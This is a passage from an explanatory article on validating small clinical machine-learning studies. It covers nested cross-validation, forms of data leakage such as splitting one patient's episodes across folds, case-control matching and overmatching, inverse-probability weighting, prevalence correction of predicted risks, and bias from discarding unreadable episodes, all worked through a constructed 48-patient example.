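3. For each of the 20 combinations, choose features and train a model on four inner folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every inner fold has served as the test.
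4. Take the combination with the best inner score, choose features and train again on all 40 patients, and classify the eight patients in the outer fold once.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other five outer folds and combine the 48 results.

The team uses the inner scores only to choose a combination, and it reports the outer result. It then runs the search again on all 48 patients to obtain the model for publication.

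Each outer fold requires fitting 20 × 5 + 1 = 101 models, so one run takes 606 models and 50 repetitions take 30,300. This is very little computing for a linear model but may be too much for a large neural network. The small sample is also a problem, because the inner models learn from only 32 patients, and the best penalty for 32 patients may be too strong for 48.

The choice of settings is also unstable. Each inner score depends on 40 patients and has a standard error of about 6 points, so when the true accuracies of two combinations differ by two or three points, the choice between them is often down to chance. The six outer folds may well end up with different penalties and different features. Datta and Miranda Soberanis saw this when they used a random forest to pick 50 gene measurements in each of 15 training sets. Only 19 measurements appeared in at least half of the lists. They say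 they validated a procedure for selecting measurements, since no single list went through the whole test.

Nested cross-validation is nearly unbiased, but it has the same random error as any other test on 48 patients. In Varma and Simon's noise simulations, it gave an average error of 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. They attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That explanation seems doubtful, because the true error on pure noise is 50% regardless of the number of training samples. A more likely cause is the leave-one-out bias described in the previous section, since their outer loop left out one sample at a time from two groups of equal size.

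### How much each mistake matters

Vabalas and colleagues investigated whether leakage could explain why small studies report higher accuracies. In the 55 autism studies they surveyed, published up to April 2019, sample size accounted for about half the variation in reported accuracy. The relation appeared across different types of data. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 among nine studies of other kinds. It was −0.61 among the five motion-tracking studies, but that is too few to show much.

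Vabalas and colleagues simulated studies of 20 to 1,000 people, using 50 features of pure noise. They analysed the data with a support vector machine that discarded the least useful features one by one, and with a logistic regression on the ten features with the largest group differences. They ran each analysis 50 times at every sample size and compared five ways of validating it.

| Validation method | Test data used to choose features? | Test data used to tune settings? | Accuracy on pure noise |
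|---|---|---|---|
| K-fold after developing the model on everyone | Yes | Yes | Well above 50%, even with 1,000 people |
| Partly nested, tuning inside the folds | Yes | No | Above 50% at every sample size |
| Partly nested, feature selection inside the folds | No | Yes | Close to 50% |
| Fully nested | No | No | About 50% |
| Single split made at the start | No | No | About 50% |

Selecting features using all the patients therefore inflated accuracy far more than tuning on all of them did. With feature selection inside the folds, the support vector machine's accuracy was still significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes, compared with only 2% for the logistic regression. The bias grew with the number of features available. Trying more settings increased it for the support vector machine, the more flexible model, but not for the logistic regression.

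Vabalas and colleagues caution that their models depended heavily on feature selection, and that tuning may matter more in other analyses. Varma and Simon's results support this, since tuning alone lowered their error rates by 8 to 12 points. Vabalas and colleagues' conclusion that K-fold cross-validation is biased applies to the version they tested, which develops the model on all participants before dividing them into folds. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation avoids this bias if the team fixes the settings in advance and repeats every other step inside the folds.

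When ten of the 50 features carried real information, the leaky method still gave higher accuracies than the nested one, often 100% with fewer than 60 people. The gap was smaller than on pure noise, so leakage inflates accuracy more when the features are less informative.

### Scaling, filling gaps and adding artificial patients

Before training, researchers often rescale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these from all 48 patients, the test patients affect the numbers the model receives. The effect is usually small, because each patient contributes only 1/48 of the average. Even a patient three standard deviations away moves it by about 0.06 standard deviations. The calculation also ignores the diagnoses, so it does not systematically favour correct predictions for the test patients.

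*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) suggests asking what information from the test data can reach the model, and how directly. By that standard, steps that use the diagnosis are the most dangerous. Datta and Miranda Soberanis provide weak evidence for this. When they selected gene measurements by how much they varied, without looking at the diagnoses, it made no difference whether they used everyone or only the training folds. But with 1,000 measurements, the penalty had reduced every weight to zero, so the model ignored its inputs and could not have benefited from a leak.

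Imputation, which means filling in missing values, can be harmless, but it leaks the diagnosis to the model if the team fills in cases and controls separately. Suppose ten cases and ten controls lack a value for one feature, and the team gives each patient the average of their own group. The ten cases now share one number and the ten controls another, so a decision tree can classify all 20 correctly even if the feature is noise. The team couldn't fill in a new patient's value this way without already knowing the diagnosis.

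Oversampling can also cause leakage. When one group is smaller, researchers sometimes add artificial patients to it by blending the data of real ones. If they do this before dividing the data, the training set can contain an artificial patient made partly from a test patient. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review of research that computes features from medical images, lists this as a recurrent error in the field. It also lists using the whole dataset, including the test patients, to fit harmonisation, which adjusts images from different scanners to a common scale.

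In all these steps, the team avoids leakage by dividing the patients first, calculating every average, adjustment and imputed value from the training patients, and applying the results unchanged to the test patients.

A feature can also leak the answer even if the training and test patients are perfectly separated. If one of the 60 features recorded a drug that doctors give only after diagnosing the condition, the model would do very well in every fold but be useless for making the diagnosis. Baygin and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction and removing every variable that is not available by then.

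### Episodes from one patient on both sides of the split

If the constructed team divides its 300 usable episodes among six folds at random, the average test episode will have about four others from the same patient in the training set. All of a patient's episodes carry the same label, so an algorithm that can identify the patient can also predict the label. If each patient's episodes were alike enough, a program that copied the label of the most similar training episode would be almost 100% accurate, even if the team had chosen each patient's label by tossing a coin.

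Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found that EEG episodes from one person formed tight clusters, while the patients and the healthy controls overlapped. They then trained several models on three public datasets, dividing the data either by episode or by person. The models included a set of decision trees and one that used a foundation model pretrained on many hours of EEG.

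| Dataset | People | Decision trees, split by episode | Decision trees, split by person | Foundation model, split by episode | Foundation model, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOD | 28 | 97% | 65% | 98% | 73% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 94% | 65% | 89% | 59% |
| MSU | 84 | 95% | 82% | 96% | 83% |

Pretraining on other people's data did not protect against this leak. Splitting by episode also made all three datasets look easy, which hid a large difference between them. Racz and Csukly prevented the leak by averaging each person's episodes into a single row, but selecting features using data from everyone, including the people in the test set, still raised the accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

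The same problem occurs with brain scans and voice recordings. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, describes a brain-scan study in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split the data by person instead of by image slice. Datta and Miranda Soberanis made a similar comparison using 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them with Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.89 when they split by recording and 0.69 when they split by person. In a second dataset, they predicted disease severity from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. The model seemed modestly predictive when they split by recording, but did no better than guessing the average severity for everyone when they split by person.

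To stop the leak, the team assigns whole patients to folds before it looks at episodes. But Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that a widely used tool for grouping records by person produced identical folds after each of ten reshuffles of the rows. Repeated cross-validation with this tool would give the same result every time, which a team might mistake for stability. Baygin and colleagues suggest checking whether the features can identify individual patients, and whether splitting by record gives much better results than splitting by patient.

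### When splitting by episode is defensible

According to Datta and Miranda Soberanis's summary, Saeb and colleagues argue that cross-validation should imitate how the model will be used. They show that splitting digital-health data by record overestimates accuracy for new people. Little and colleagues argued the opposite side in a reply about when splitting by record is defensible.

Using the same person's data for training and testing is most clearly justified when the model is meant for people it was trained on. A device that warns one person of epileptic seizures, for example, can learn from that person's earlier seizures and be tested on whether it predicts later ones. Holding out all of that person's data would instead test whether the device works for someone new. Splitting the recordings at random is still risky, because two stretches recorded a minute apart may be nearly identical.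 Training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones comes closer to real use.

This defence does not apply to the constructed study. Its model is supposed to tell whether a person has the condition, and the team already knows this for everyone in the training data. In seizure prediction, by contrast, the same person supplies both the periods before seizures and the quiet periods between them, so recognising the person does not reveal which kind of period the data come from.

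Researchers have rarely tested seizure-prediction models on new patients. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction*, searched three databases for scalp-electrode studies. Only 21 articles, or 4% of the published work on seizure prediction, tested their models on patients who were not in the training data. The most common approach in those 21 was to adapt the model with a small amount of data from each new patient, so many of these models would not work on a new patient straight away.

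The other 96% may still be valid, since some of those models may be intended for the patients who supplied the data. But they do not show that a device would work for a person it has never recorded, and according to the review, random splitting can make their results too optimistic.

### The analyst's repeated attempts

Researchers can also leak test information through their choice of analysis. Suppose the team in the constructed example runs a correct nested cross-validation and gets 65%. It then tries a different signal filter, longer episodes and another algorithm, and stops when it reaches 79%. Each analysis is free of leakage on its own, but the team used the test results to decide which one to keep. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage.

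*Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examined the practice of trying many classifiers and reporting only the best result. It tested ten standard classification methods, several with different settings and ways of selecting genes, on real gene-expression data. It considered the bias from choosing the best settings separately from the bias from choosing the best method, and called the effect of choosing the best classifier drastic. Readers cannot see either bias when a paper reports only the winning method.

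Nested cross-validation can account for such choices if the team lists the options in advance and chooses among them in the inner loop, but not for ideas the team has after seeing the outer result. For those, the team can write down its analysis plan beforehand, report the result of every attempt, or test the final model on new patients.

Many teams in a field can test their models on the same patients. In Racz and Csukly's survey of the schizophrenia literature, 43 of 95 papers used the same public dataset of 28 people. Each new team knows which methods did well on those 28 and has a reason to try to beat them. The best published accuracy may then partly reflect the peculiarities of those 28 people, even if every team cross-validated correctly.

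### How common leakage is

Racz and Csukly's survey is also one of the most detailed recent measurements of leakage. The 95 papers contained 119 separate evaluations. Seventy-four had leakage from splitting the data by episode instead of by person, from choosing features using everyone's data, or from both. Twenty-five had neither, and the other 20 were described too incompletely to tell. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without it. Those medians come from different studies, so other differences could contribute to the gap. However, six of the papers split the same data both ways, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when they split by person.

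Other reviews also often find leakage. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found that only 27% of the 45 cases it assessed had no potential source of leakage. Walle and Bargshady report, without giving counts, that studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder frequently chose features before dividing the data, and that few made clear whether the data had been divided by person. According to the radiomics review, Kapoor and Narayanan documented leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

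*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a review published in April 2026, reached a very different conclusion, rating 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies at low risk of leakage. Part of the difference may reflect less leakage in these studies. Low risk was most common among those that used external datasets, and a brain-imaging study doesn't have to cut each person's data into hundreds of episodes. But the ratings also relied on the papers' descriptions of their own methods, which the review acknowledges can miss subtle leaks.

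These figures cannot be combined into a single leakage rate for clinical machine learning, because the reviews cover different fields and apply different criteria. They suggest that leakage is especially common where researchers cut long recordings from a few people into many episodes, as in the constructed study. Readers often cannot check for leakage themselves. Of the 95 schizophrenia papers, 22 did not explain their methods well enough to show whether leakage occurred, and only three provided their code.

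## What matching the controls does to a predictive model

The team in the constructed study matched each of its 24 cases with a control of the same sex and about the same age. Matching is standard and legitimate, unlike leakage. But matched controls differ from the patients a doctor would test, so matching affects both what a model can learn and how its accuracy should be interpreted.

### Individual and frequency matching

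In individual matching, researchers choose one or more controls for each case, as the team in the constructed example did. In frequency matching, they choose the controls as a group, so that the share of women over 60, for example, is the same as among the cases. The difference is often small. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, note that if researchers match only on characteristics that many people share, such as sex and age band, any control could be paired with any case of the same sex and age band, and they advise combining such pairs in the analysis.

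Researchers often use matching to study causes. In a study of whether a workplace chemical causes a disease, for example, age can distort the result because it can affect both exposure and disease. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) includes among its three principles that other factors should not distort the comparison between levels of exposure.

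Matching alone does not remove this distortion. Mansournia's team describe an invented population in which an exposure doubles the odds of disease at every age, but most of the exposed people are young and therefore at low risk. The unadjusted odds ratio (the odds of disease in exposed people divided by the odds in unexposed people) is 0.86, which makes the exposure look protective. Matching on age raises it to 1.68, but researchers get the correct value of 2.00 only if they also adjust for age in the analysis.

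A doctor using a predictive model wants to know how likely a patient is to have the condition, and the patient's age helps to answer that whether or not age is a cause.

### The benefit: age cannot pass for disease

A 2026 brain-imaging study of myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) shows the problem that matching prevents. Its 106 patients had an average age of 45, compared with 40 for its 67 healthy controls. The best models used the volume, surface area and thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and had a cross-validated AUC of 0.86. The cortex thins with age, so a model can use such features to distinguish older people from younger ones.

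If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, the study's averages and standard deviations give the AUC of age alone:

AUC = Φ(5.27 / √(12.39² + 12.11²)) = Φ(0.30) = 0.62

This is far below 0.86, so the age gap cannot explain the whole result, but it could account for a few hundredths of the AUC. An AUC of 0.86 corresponds to a gap of 1.53 standard deviations between the groups' average scores, and the groups' average ages differ by 0.43 standard deviations. If the model's scores correlated with age at 0.5 within each group, age would account for 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.22, of the 1.53. With controls of the same ages as the patients, the AUC would then be about 0.82.

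In the constructed study, matching on age gives age an AUC of about 0.5, along with any feature that would otherwise differ between the groups only because of age. Matching can also make estimates more precise without adding patients. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that in many settings matching is at least as efficient as any other way of using covariates to choose controls.

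Researchers who do not match their controls can guard against bias by reporting how well age alone predicts the condition. Ellis and Patel list irrelevant or unreported baselines among the sources of bias in biomedical machine learning in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*. This check is useless after matching on age, because age alone will always score about 0.5.

### The cost: age cannot help to predict disease

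Suppose age and a blood marker each separate cases from controls by one standard deviation and are independent within each group. Each alone has an AUC of Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. The best combination separates the groups by √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of Φ(1), or 0.84.

In an age-matched study, patients and controls do not differ in age, so the combination can only reach 0.76. An algorithm trained on that study will also give age a weight near zero. The model will then reach only 0.76 on ordinary patients too, although a model that used their ages could have reached 0.84.

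The loss is greater if the marker rises with age. Matched controls are older than typical people without the condition, so their marker values are higher and closer to those of the cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between marker and age, the gap in the marker shrinks from 1 standard deviation to 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

| AUC | In the population | In an age-matched study |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |
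| Independent marker alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Age and independent marker | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Correlated marker alone | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Age and correlated marker | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With the correlated marker, an algorithm trained on the matched study would learn to subtract the effect of age. On ordinary patients, its model would have an AUC of 0.66, lower than that of the marker alone.

Matching also makes it hard to measure a marker's added value, which is the improvement it brings to a model that already uses age. In the table, the correlated marker adds 0.03 to the AUC in the population but seems to add 0.16 in the matched study. The matched study overstates the marker's added value by a factor of about five, even though it understates how well the marker performs on its own.

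In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) used simulations and data on critically ill patients to show that standard analyses of matched studies underestimated how well markers performed alone and overestimated their added value by a factor of two to ten. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two markers.

Pencina (2012), in *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers*, suggests this may help explain why heart-disease markers can look promising in early matched studies and then add little in cohorts. Pencina also describes two papers that tested similar markers and reached opposite conclusions about their added value. Participants' ages spanned about forty years in one cohort and only four in the other. A narrow age range has much the same effect as matching, because age can predict little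 when everyone is about the same age.

Matching does not always exaggerate added value. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested BOADICEA, a model that predicts breast cancer from age, genetic variants and other risk factors. They used a cohort of 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed the disease within ten years. They repeatedly drew samples of 163 cases and 163 controls to compare each sample's results with the correct results from the full cohort.

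The genetic information improved the C-index, a version of the AUC for events that occur over time, by 10 percentage points in the full cohort, 7 in unmatched samples and 4 in samples matched on non-genetic risk. Part of the gap between the full cohort and the samples probably comes from how the C-index is calculated. It includes pairs of women who both develop cancer, and scores whether the model gave the earlier case the higher risk. Such pairs make up about 2% of the comparisons in the full cohort but about a third in a sample that is half cases. The non-genetic factors were also weak predictors in these women, so matching on them could remove little accuracy.

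Researchers can instead compare cases only with controls of the same age and average the results. This measures how well a marker separates cases from controls of the same age, which may be what they want to know. Janes and Pepe consider some adjustment of this kind essential in a matched study. But Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case–control designs*, warn that the adjusted result does not measure how much the marker improves prediction beyond age alone in the population.

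### Weighting the controls

If researchers know which population the controls came from, they can correct the accuracy estimate by inverse-probability weighting, which weights each person by one divided by their chance of entering the study. Each person then represents everyone like them in that population.

Suppose that most of the constructed cases are over 60, so that only six of the 24 matched controls are younger and 18 are older. The hospital's records list 900 patients without the condition, 600 of them under 60 and 300 older. Each younger control then represents 600/6 = 100 patients, and each older one represents 300/18 = 16.7. If the model correctly leaves all six younger controls and 12 of the 18 older ones unflagged, the ordinary specificity is 18/24, or 75%. The weighted specificity is

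(6 × 100 + 12 × 16.7) / 900 = 89%

The unweighted figure is too low because the study has too many of the older people whom the model tends to flag by mistake.

The same weights correct the AUC. In *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, Huang (2016) weights each case-control pair by the product of its two members' weights, then calculates the weighted proportion of pairs in which the case scores higher. In simulations of frequency-matched studies, the ordinary AUC was about 2 to 7 points too low, while the weighted AUC was almost unbiased. Huang notes that the ordinary AUC can be too high in other settings.

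Huang also simulated two markers that both had a true AUC of 0.76. One had a correlation of 0.5 with the characteristic used for matching, and the other had a correlation of 0.1. The first marker's AUC appeared to be about four points lower. With 400 cases and 400 controls, a standard test gave a significant difference between the markers in about 62% of the simulated studies, instead of the 5% expected for equally good markers.

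Weighting matters even more for calibration. In the breast-cancer cohort, 1.69 times as many women developed cancer as BOADICEA predicted. In the unmatched samples, Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues estimated this ratio as 18.38 without weights and 1.68 with them.

These corrections work best in a nested case–control study, in which researchers draw both groups from a cohort whose members they have already listed. If the controls answered an advertisement, nobody knows what chance each had of entering the study. Weighting cannot make up for small numbers either. In the constructed example, six younger controls carry two-thirds of the weight. The model correctly left all six unflagged, but the 95% Wilson interval for specificity in that age group runs from 61% to 100%.

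### When half the patients are cases

One-to-one matching fixes the share of cases at 50%, and at that share the positive predictive value in the constructed study is 77%. Suppose doctors use the model on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have the condition. With a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 75%, the model flags about 17 of the 20 patients with the condition and 245 of the 980 without it. Only 17 of the 262 flagged patients have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 6%.

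This positive predictive value is uncertain because the specificity is uncertain. It would be about 4% if specificity were 55%, the bottom of its 95% interval, and about 12% if specificity were 88%, the top. A patient's risk was already only one in 50 before the test, and a negative result would lower it to less than one in 200.

The model's predicted risks are also too high for such a population, because the algorithm learned them from a group in which half the patients were cases. For logistic regression, Bansal and Pepe give the standard correction, which changes only the model's intercept:

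logit(corrected risk) = logit(study risk) − logit(share of cases in the study) + logit(share of cases in the population)

The logit of a risk p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the constructed study, half the participants are cases, and the logit of 0.5 is 0. If 2% of patients have the condition in practice, the correction subtracts 3.89 from every patient's logit, which divides the odds by 49. A patient with a risk of 80% in the study has odds of 4, so the corrected odds are 4/49 and the corrected risk is 7.5%. The correction does not change the AUC. A hospital where a different percentage of patients have the condition would need a different correction.

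This formula ignores the matching. It would give a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same study risk the same corrected risk, even if the condition is much more common at 80. Bansal and Pepe therefore propose a two-stage correction that uses each patient's matching characteristics:

logit(corrected risk) = logit(study risk from age and marker) − logit(study risk from age alone) + logit(population risk from age alone)

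In a study with exact one-to-one matching, the risk from age alone is 50% at every age, so the middle term is zero. Suppose the condition affects 1% of 50-year-olds and 5% of 80-year-olds in the population. A study risk of 80% then becomes a corrected risk of 3.9% for a 50-year-old and 17.4% for an 80-year-old. This correction restores the predictive value of age, but it requires data on how common the condition is at each age in the population, which the constructed study's 48 patients cannot provide.

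Bansal and Pepe used this method to test whether matching is worthwhile. In their simulations, matching made most measures of added value more precise but some less precise. The gains were smaller when a study had more controls per case.

### Matching on a consequence of the disease

Some characteristics that look like risk factors are consequences of the disease or closely correlated with it. Matching on them, an error called overmatching, removes part of the signal the model is meant to find.

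Suppose the constructed condition raises the heart rate, and the team matches controls to cases on resting heart rate as well as age and sex. Heart rate separates cases from ordinary controls by 1.2 standard deviations. One of the 60 features has a correlation of 0.8 with heart rate and separates the same groups by 1 standard deviation. After matching, the gap in that feature is 1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. Its AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.51, and the team would probably conclude, wrongly, that the feature was useless.

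*Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* (Ngo, Inouye and colleagues, 2017) describes how overmatching could happen in the researchers' own study of whether patients who became confused after surgery had more interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation. They matched patients on several factors, including blood vessel disease. If this disease raises interleukin-6, both members of a matched pair with the disease will have high levels, and the difference between them will be too small. The researchers found little evidence of overmatching in their data.

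It's often unclear whether a characteristic is a cause, a consequence or a step between the two. *Screening for Preterm Birth*, a 2019 study, matched one group of controls on age and another on both age and body mass index. The researchers searched for markers using only the first group, because body mass index might be a step on the path to early birth. More than 40% of the cases had also given birth close to term and were probably already similar to the controls, so a search using more closely matched controls could have missed real differences.

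*The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* (Considine, 2019) discusses the opposite approach, anti-matching, in which researchers deliberately choose controls who differ from the cases on known risk factors such as age. This may help reveal weak markers in an early search, but it would be a poor way to train or test a predictive model because the model could use age to tell the groups apart.

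### Controls who are too healthy

Controls matched on age and sex can still differ in other ways from the people a doctor would test. Many studies use healthy volunteers, and some exclude those with borderline results, the people a model is most likely to flag by mistake.

*Clinical validity of IntelliSpace Cognition digital assessment platform in mild cognitive impairment* examines how well a set of computerised tests separates people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy older adults. Before matching, the researchers removed potential controls who scored low on a brief test of mental function and on a test of memory for words. People who do badly on those tests probably tend to do badly on the computerised ones too, so removing them is likely to raise the measured specificity.

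Screening the controls can have a large effect on AUC. Suppose a test score separates cases from people without the condition by one standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.76. If the researchers use the same test to remove the worst-scoring 16% of potential controls, the AUC rises to 0.84. Screening with a different test would raise it less, by an amount that depends on how closely the two tests are correlated.

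Excluding borderline controls therefore raises accuracy, while matching on a useful predictor usually lowers it. In the earlier example with an independent marker, age-matching reduced the AUC from 0.84 to 0.76, and removing the worst 16% of controls would return it to 0.84. The study would then report the correct figure for age and marker together, even though its model did not use age. In real studies the two errors will seldom cancel exactly, and readers usually can't tell which is larger.

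The usual advice is to recruit controls from the patients who would take the test in practice. A 2020 review, *Metabolomic Biomarkers for Detection, Prognosis and Identifying Recurrence in Endometrial Cancer*, says that controls should include women who are investigated for bleeding after the menopause and turn out not to have cancer. It also recommends matching, where feasible, on age, ethnicity, body mass index, other illnesses and lifestyle. Such matching is doubtful for a predictive model, because obesity is a strong risk factor for this cancer and a model could not learn to use it from matched groups.

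*Development of a clinical prediction model using volatile organic compounds*, a 2026 protocol for a breath test for cancer of the gullet, avoids this problem. The researchers plan to recruit controls from lists of endoscopy patients and outpatients, so that their symptoms resemble those of the cases. They will not match individual controls on smoking or drinking, but will examine the influence of both in the analysis. This seems the better design for prediction because it keeps the comparison realistic without discarding useful risk factors.

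### How much 24 pairs can match

Matching on more characteristics soon leaves some cases without a matching control. Suppose the team in the constructed example wants exact matches on sex, five age bands, three types of ward, smoking and diabetes. That gives 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations. If each of 200 potential controls were equally likely to have any of these combinations, nearly one case in five would have no match. In practice, the controls would cluster in the common combinations, and cases with unusual combinations would be the hardest to match.

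Ngo and colleagues started with 49 eligible cases and 143 eligible controls. They required exact matches on four characteristics and close matches on age and a cognitive score, which left 39 pairs. Vascular disease affected 45% of the original cases but 38% of the matched ones. Strict matching can therefore make the cases, as well as the controls, less representative.

Mansournia and colleagues advise researchers studying causes to match only on a few strong, well-measured confounders. Pencina recommends matching as little as possible in early marker research, and not matching on age or other important predictors. In the constructed study, 24 pairs can probably support matching on age and sex at most, and the team should still report how common the condition is at each age if it can find out.

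The groups will still differ by chance on characteristics the team did not match. With 24 patients in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/24) = 0.29 standard deviations. About one characteristic in 20 will differ by more than 0.57 standard deviations even if there is no difference in the population. A difference of that size gives an AUC of about 0.66 in these 48 patients.

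Hospital and recording device are more dangerous because a model may be able to identify them almost perfectly. Suppose 20 of the 24 cases came from one hospital and 20 of the 24 controls from another. A model that recognised only the hospital's equipment would classify 40 of the 48 patients correctly, or 83%, which is better than the constructed study's 79%. This could happen even if age and sex matched perfectly in every pair.

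Site and device are therefore good characteristics to match on. A patient's hospital may help somewhat in predicting risk, but equipment noise has no medical value, so the model loses little. The hypothetical team could recruit both members of each pair at the same hospital and record them on the same device in the same month. For laboratory samples, the reporting guideline *STrengthening the Reporting of OBservational studies in Epidemiology* calls for a description of any matching by storage time and batch. The 2023 review *MS-Based Proteomics of Body Fluids* recommends recruiting at several centres, because researchers can't match on every possible confounder and a single centre can have its own biases.

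### Keeping pairs in the same fold

Matched patients are not independent, so Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues recommend putting each case and its control in the same fold. In *Random forests for the analysis of matched case–control studies*, Schauberger, Klug and Berger (2024) also keep each matched set together when resampling.

If the hypothetical team assigned individuals to six balanced folds and ignored the pairs, each patient's partner would be in the training data five times out of six. The partner has the same sex, almost the same age and the opposite diagnosis. An algorithm that copied the diagnosis of the training patient closest in age and sex would often be wrong, and its accuracy could fall well below 50%. Splitting pairs between folds tends to make a model look worse, whereas splitting one patient's episodes between folds makes it look better.

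Matching also affects the choice of algorithm. The standard method for matched data, conditional logistic regression, compares the members of each pair. It gives every pair its own intercept, then eliminates the intercepts. Schauberger and colleagues built a random forest on the same principle because conventional machine-learning methods ignore the matching.

This approach suits research into risk factors, but a new patient has no matched partner. Picking the case from a pair is also easier than classifying one person. If an independent marker separates the groups by one standard deviation, choosing the higher value in each pair is right 76% of the time, while a threshold midway between the group averages classifies 69% of individuals correctly. Accuracy within pairs therefore measures performance on an easier task than the doctor's, which is to classify a single patient.

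### Matching in a study of deaths from epilepsy

*Interictal EEG and ECG for SUDEP Risk Assessment*, the study of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy described in the first section, shows several of these effects together. The researchers looked for two living controls for each of the 30 patients who died, and found 58 in total. Each control had to be the same sex as the patient who died, no more than four years older or younger, and admitted to the same centre no more than a year before or after.

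Matching within centres was a strength because every centre supplied both patients who died and controls, so a model would gain little by recognising one centre's equipment. Matching on year of admission also helped protect against changes in equipment over time.

The best model combined brain and heart recordings from 24 of the patients who died and 46 controls. It had a median cross-validated AUC of 0.77, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 69%. That AUC measures how well the recordings separate patients of similar age, sex and centre, so it leaves out anything age and sex might have contributed.

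The groups still differed in other ways. Seven of the 30 patients who died had had at least 50 tonic–clonic seizures (convulsions of the whole body), compared with two of the 58 controls, although the seizure count was unknown for more than a third of each group. Frequent seizures of this type are a leading risk factor for sudden death. Depression affected 16 of the controls and two of the patients who died. A model could have detected effects of either difference, or of the treatments, in the recordings.

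A predictive model can legitimately use signs of frequent seizures if they also occur in new patients. But a doctor can simply ask about seizures, so the important question is what the recordings add to the patient's history. The researchers left clinical information out of their models, partly because much of it was missing, so the AUC of 0.77 does not show what the recordings add. Matching on the number of seizures would not have shown this either, because it would have removed the predictive value of the history.

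The share of deaths is also far higher in the study than in practice. Deaths made up 34% of the 70 patients, and at that share the model's positive predictive value is about 51%. If one in 100 similar patients died this way, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 2%.

The paper describes random five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping matched patients in the same fold. The researchers also trained the model on seven centres and tested it on the eighth. This kept each matched set together because they had matched patients within centres. The mean AUC for this second test is 0.79 in the abstract but 0.734 in the results, where the AUC for individual centres ranges from 0.5 to 1.0. Such a wide range is unsurprising with only three or four deaths per centre on average.

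## Discarding episodes because of artefacts or unclear outcomes

After matching its patients, the team in the constructed study discarded 100 of the 400 episodes because of artefacts. Some loss is unavoidable, since a recording from a loose electrode reveals little about a patient's heart, but a doctor using the model will have to deal with unreadable episodes too.

### Three kinds of exclusion

Researchers most often exclude data because the signal is unreadable. For example, when a nurse flushes an arterial line, the researchers remove that stretch of recording or the whole episode. The patient stays in the study but with less data.

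If none of a patient's episodes is readable, the researchers have to exclude the patient. Suppose the hypothetical team had recruited 28 cases instead of 24, but four moved too much to provide a usable episode. The sensitivity would still be 20 out of 24, or 83%, although the model would have detected only 20 of the 28 recruited cases, or 71%. In a matched study, each excluded case also leaves a control without a matching case.

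Researchers also exclude episodes and patients whose outcome is hard to label. In Ackerman and colleagues' study of children with brain injuries, an event was a pressure inside the skull of at least 20 centimetres of water for ten minutes, and a control period was six hours spent entirely below 20. A stretch in which the pressure rose above 20 for only five minutes was neither. Leaving out such stretches makes the labels more reliable, but a monitor on a ward has to process them too. Readers can easily miss this exclusion because the excluded signal may be free of artefacts and the paper may present the rule as a definition.

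### When discarding episodes biases the result

The constructed team lost more episodes from cases than from controls.

| | Recorded | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case episodes | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 |
| Control episodes | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 |

The model detects 119 of the 140 usable case episodes, or 85%. That is 60% of the 200 case episodes the team recorded. (These figures count single episodes, whereas the study's sensitivity of 83% counts patients.)

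The 85% is the model's performance on readable signals, and the 60% is the performance of a device that gives no alarm when the signal is unreadable. The 85% may be more useful for a diagnostic test, because a nurse can reattach the sensor and record again. If the device is meant to warn of an emergency, the 60% is more realistic, because the emergency can happen while the signal is unreadable.

The amount of bias depends on how the model would have done on the discarded episodes:

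bias in sensitivity = share of case episodes discarded × (sensitivity on kept episodes − sensitivity on discarded episodes)

If the model would also have detected 85% of the 60 discarded episodes, discarding them causes no bias. If it would have detected half of them, sensitivity across all 200 episodes is 149/200, or about 75%, and the reported figure is about 10 points too high. If it would have detected none, the reported figure is about 25 points too high.

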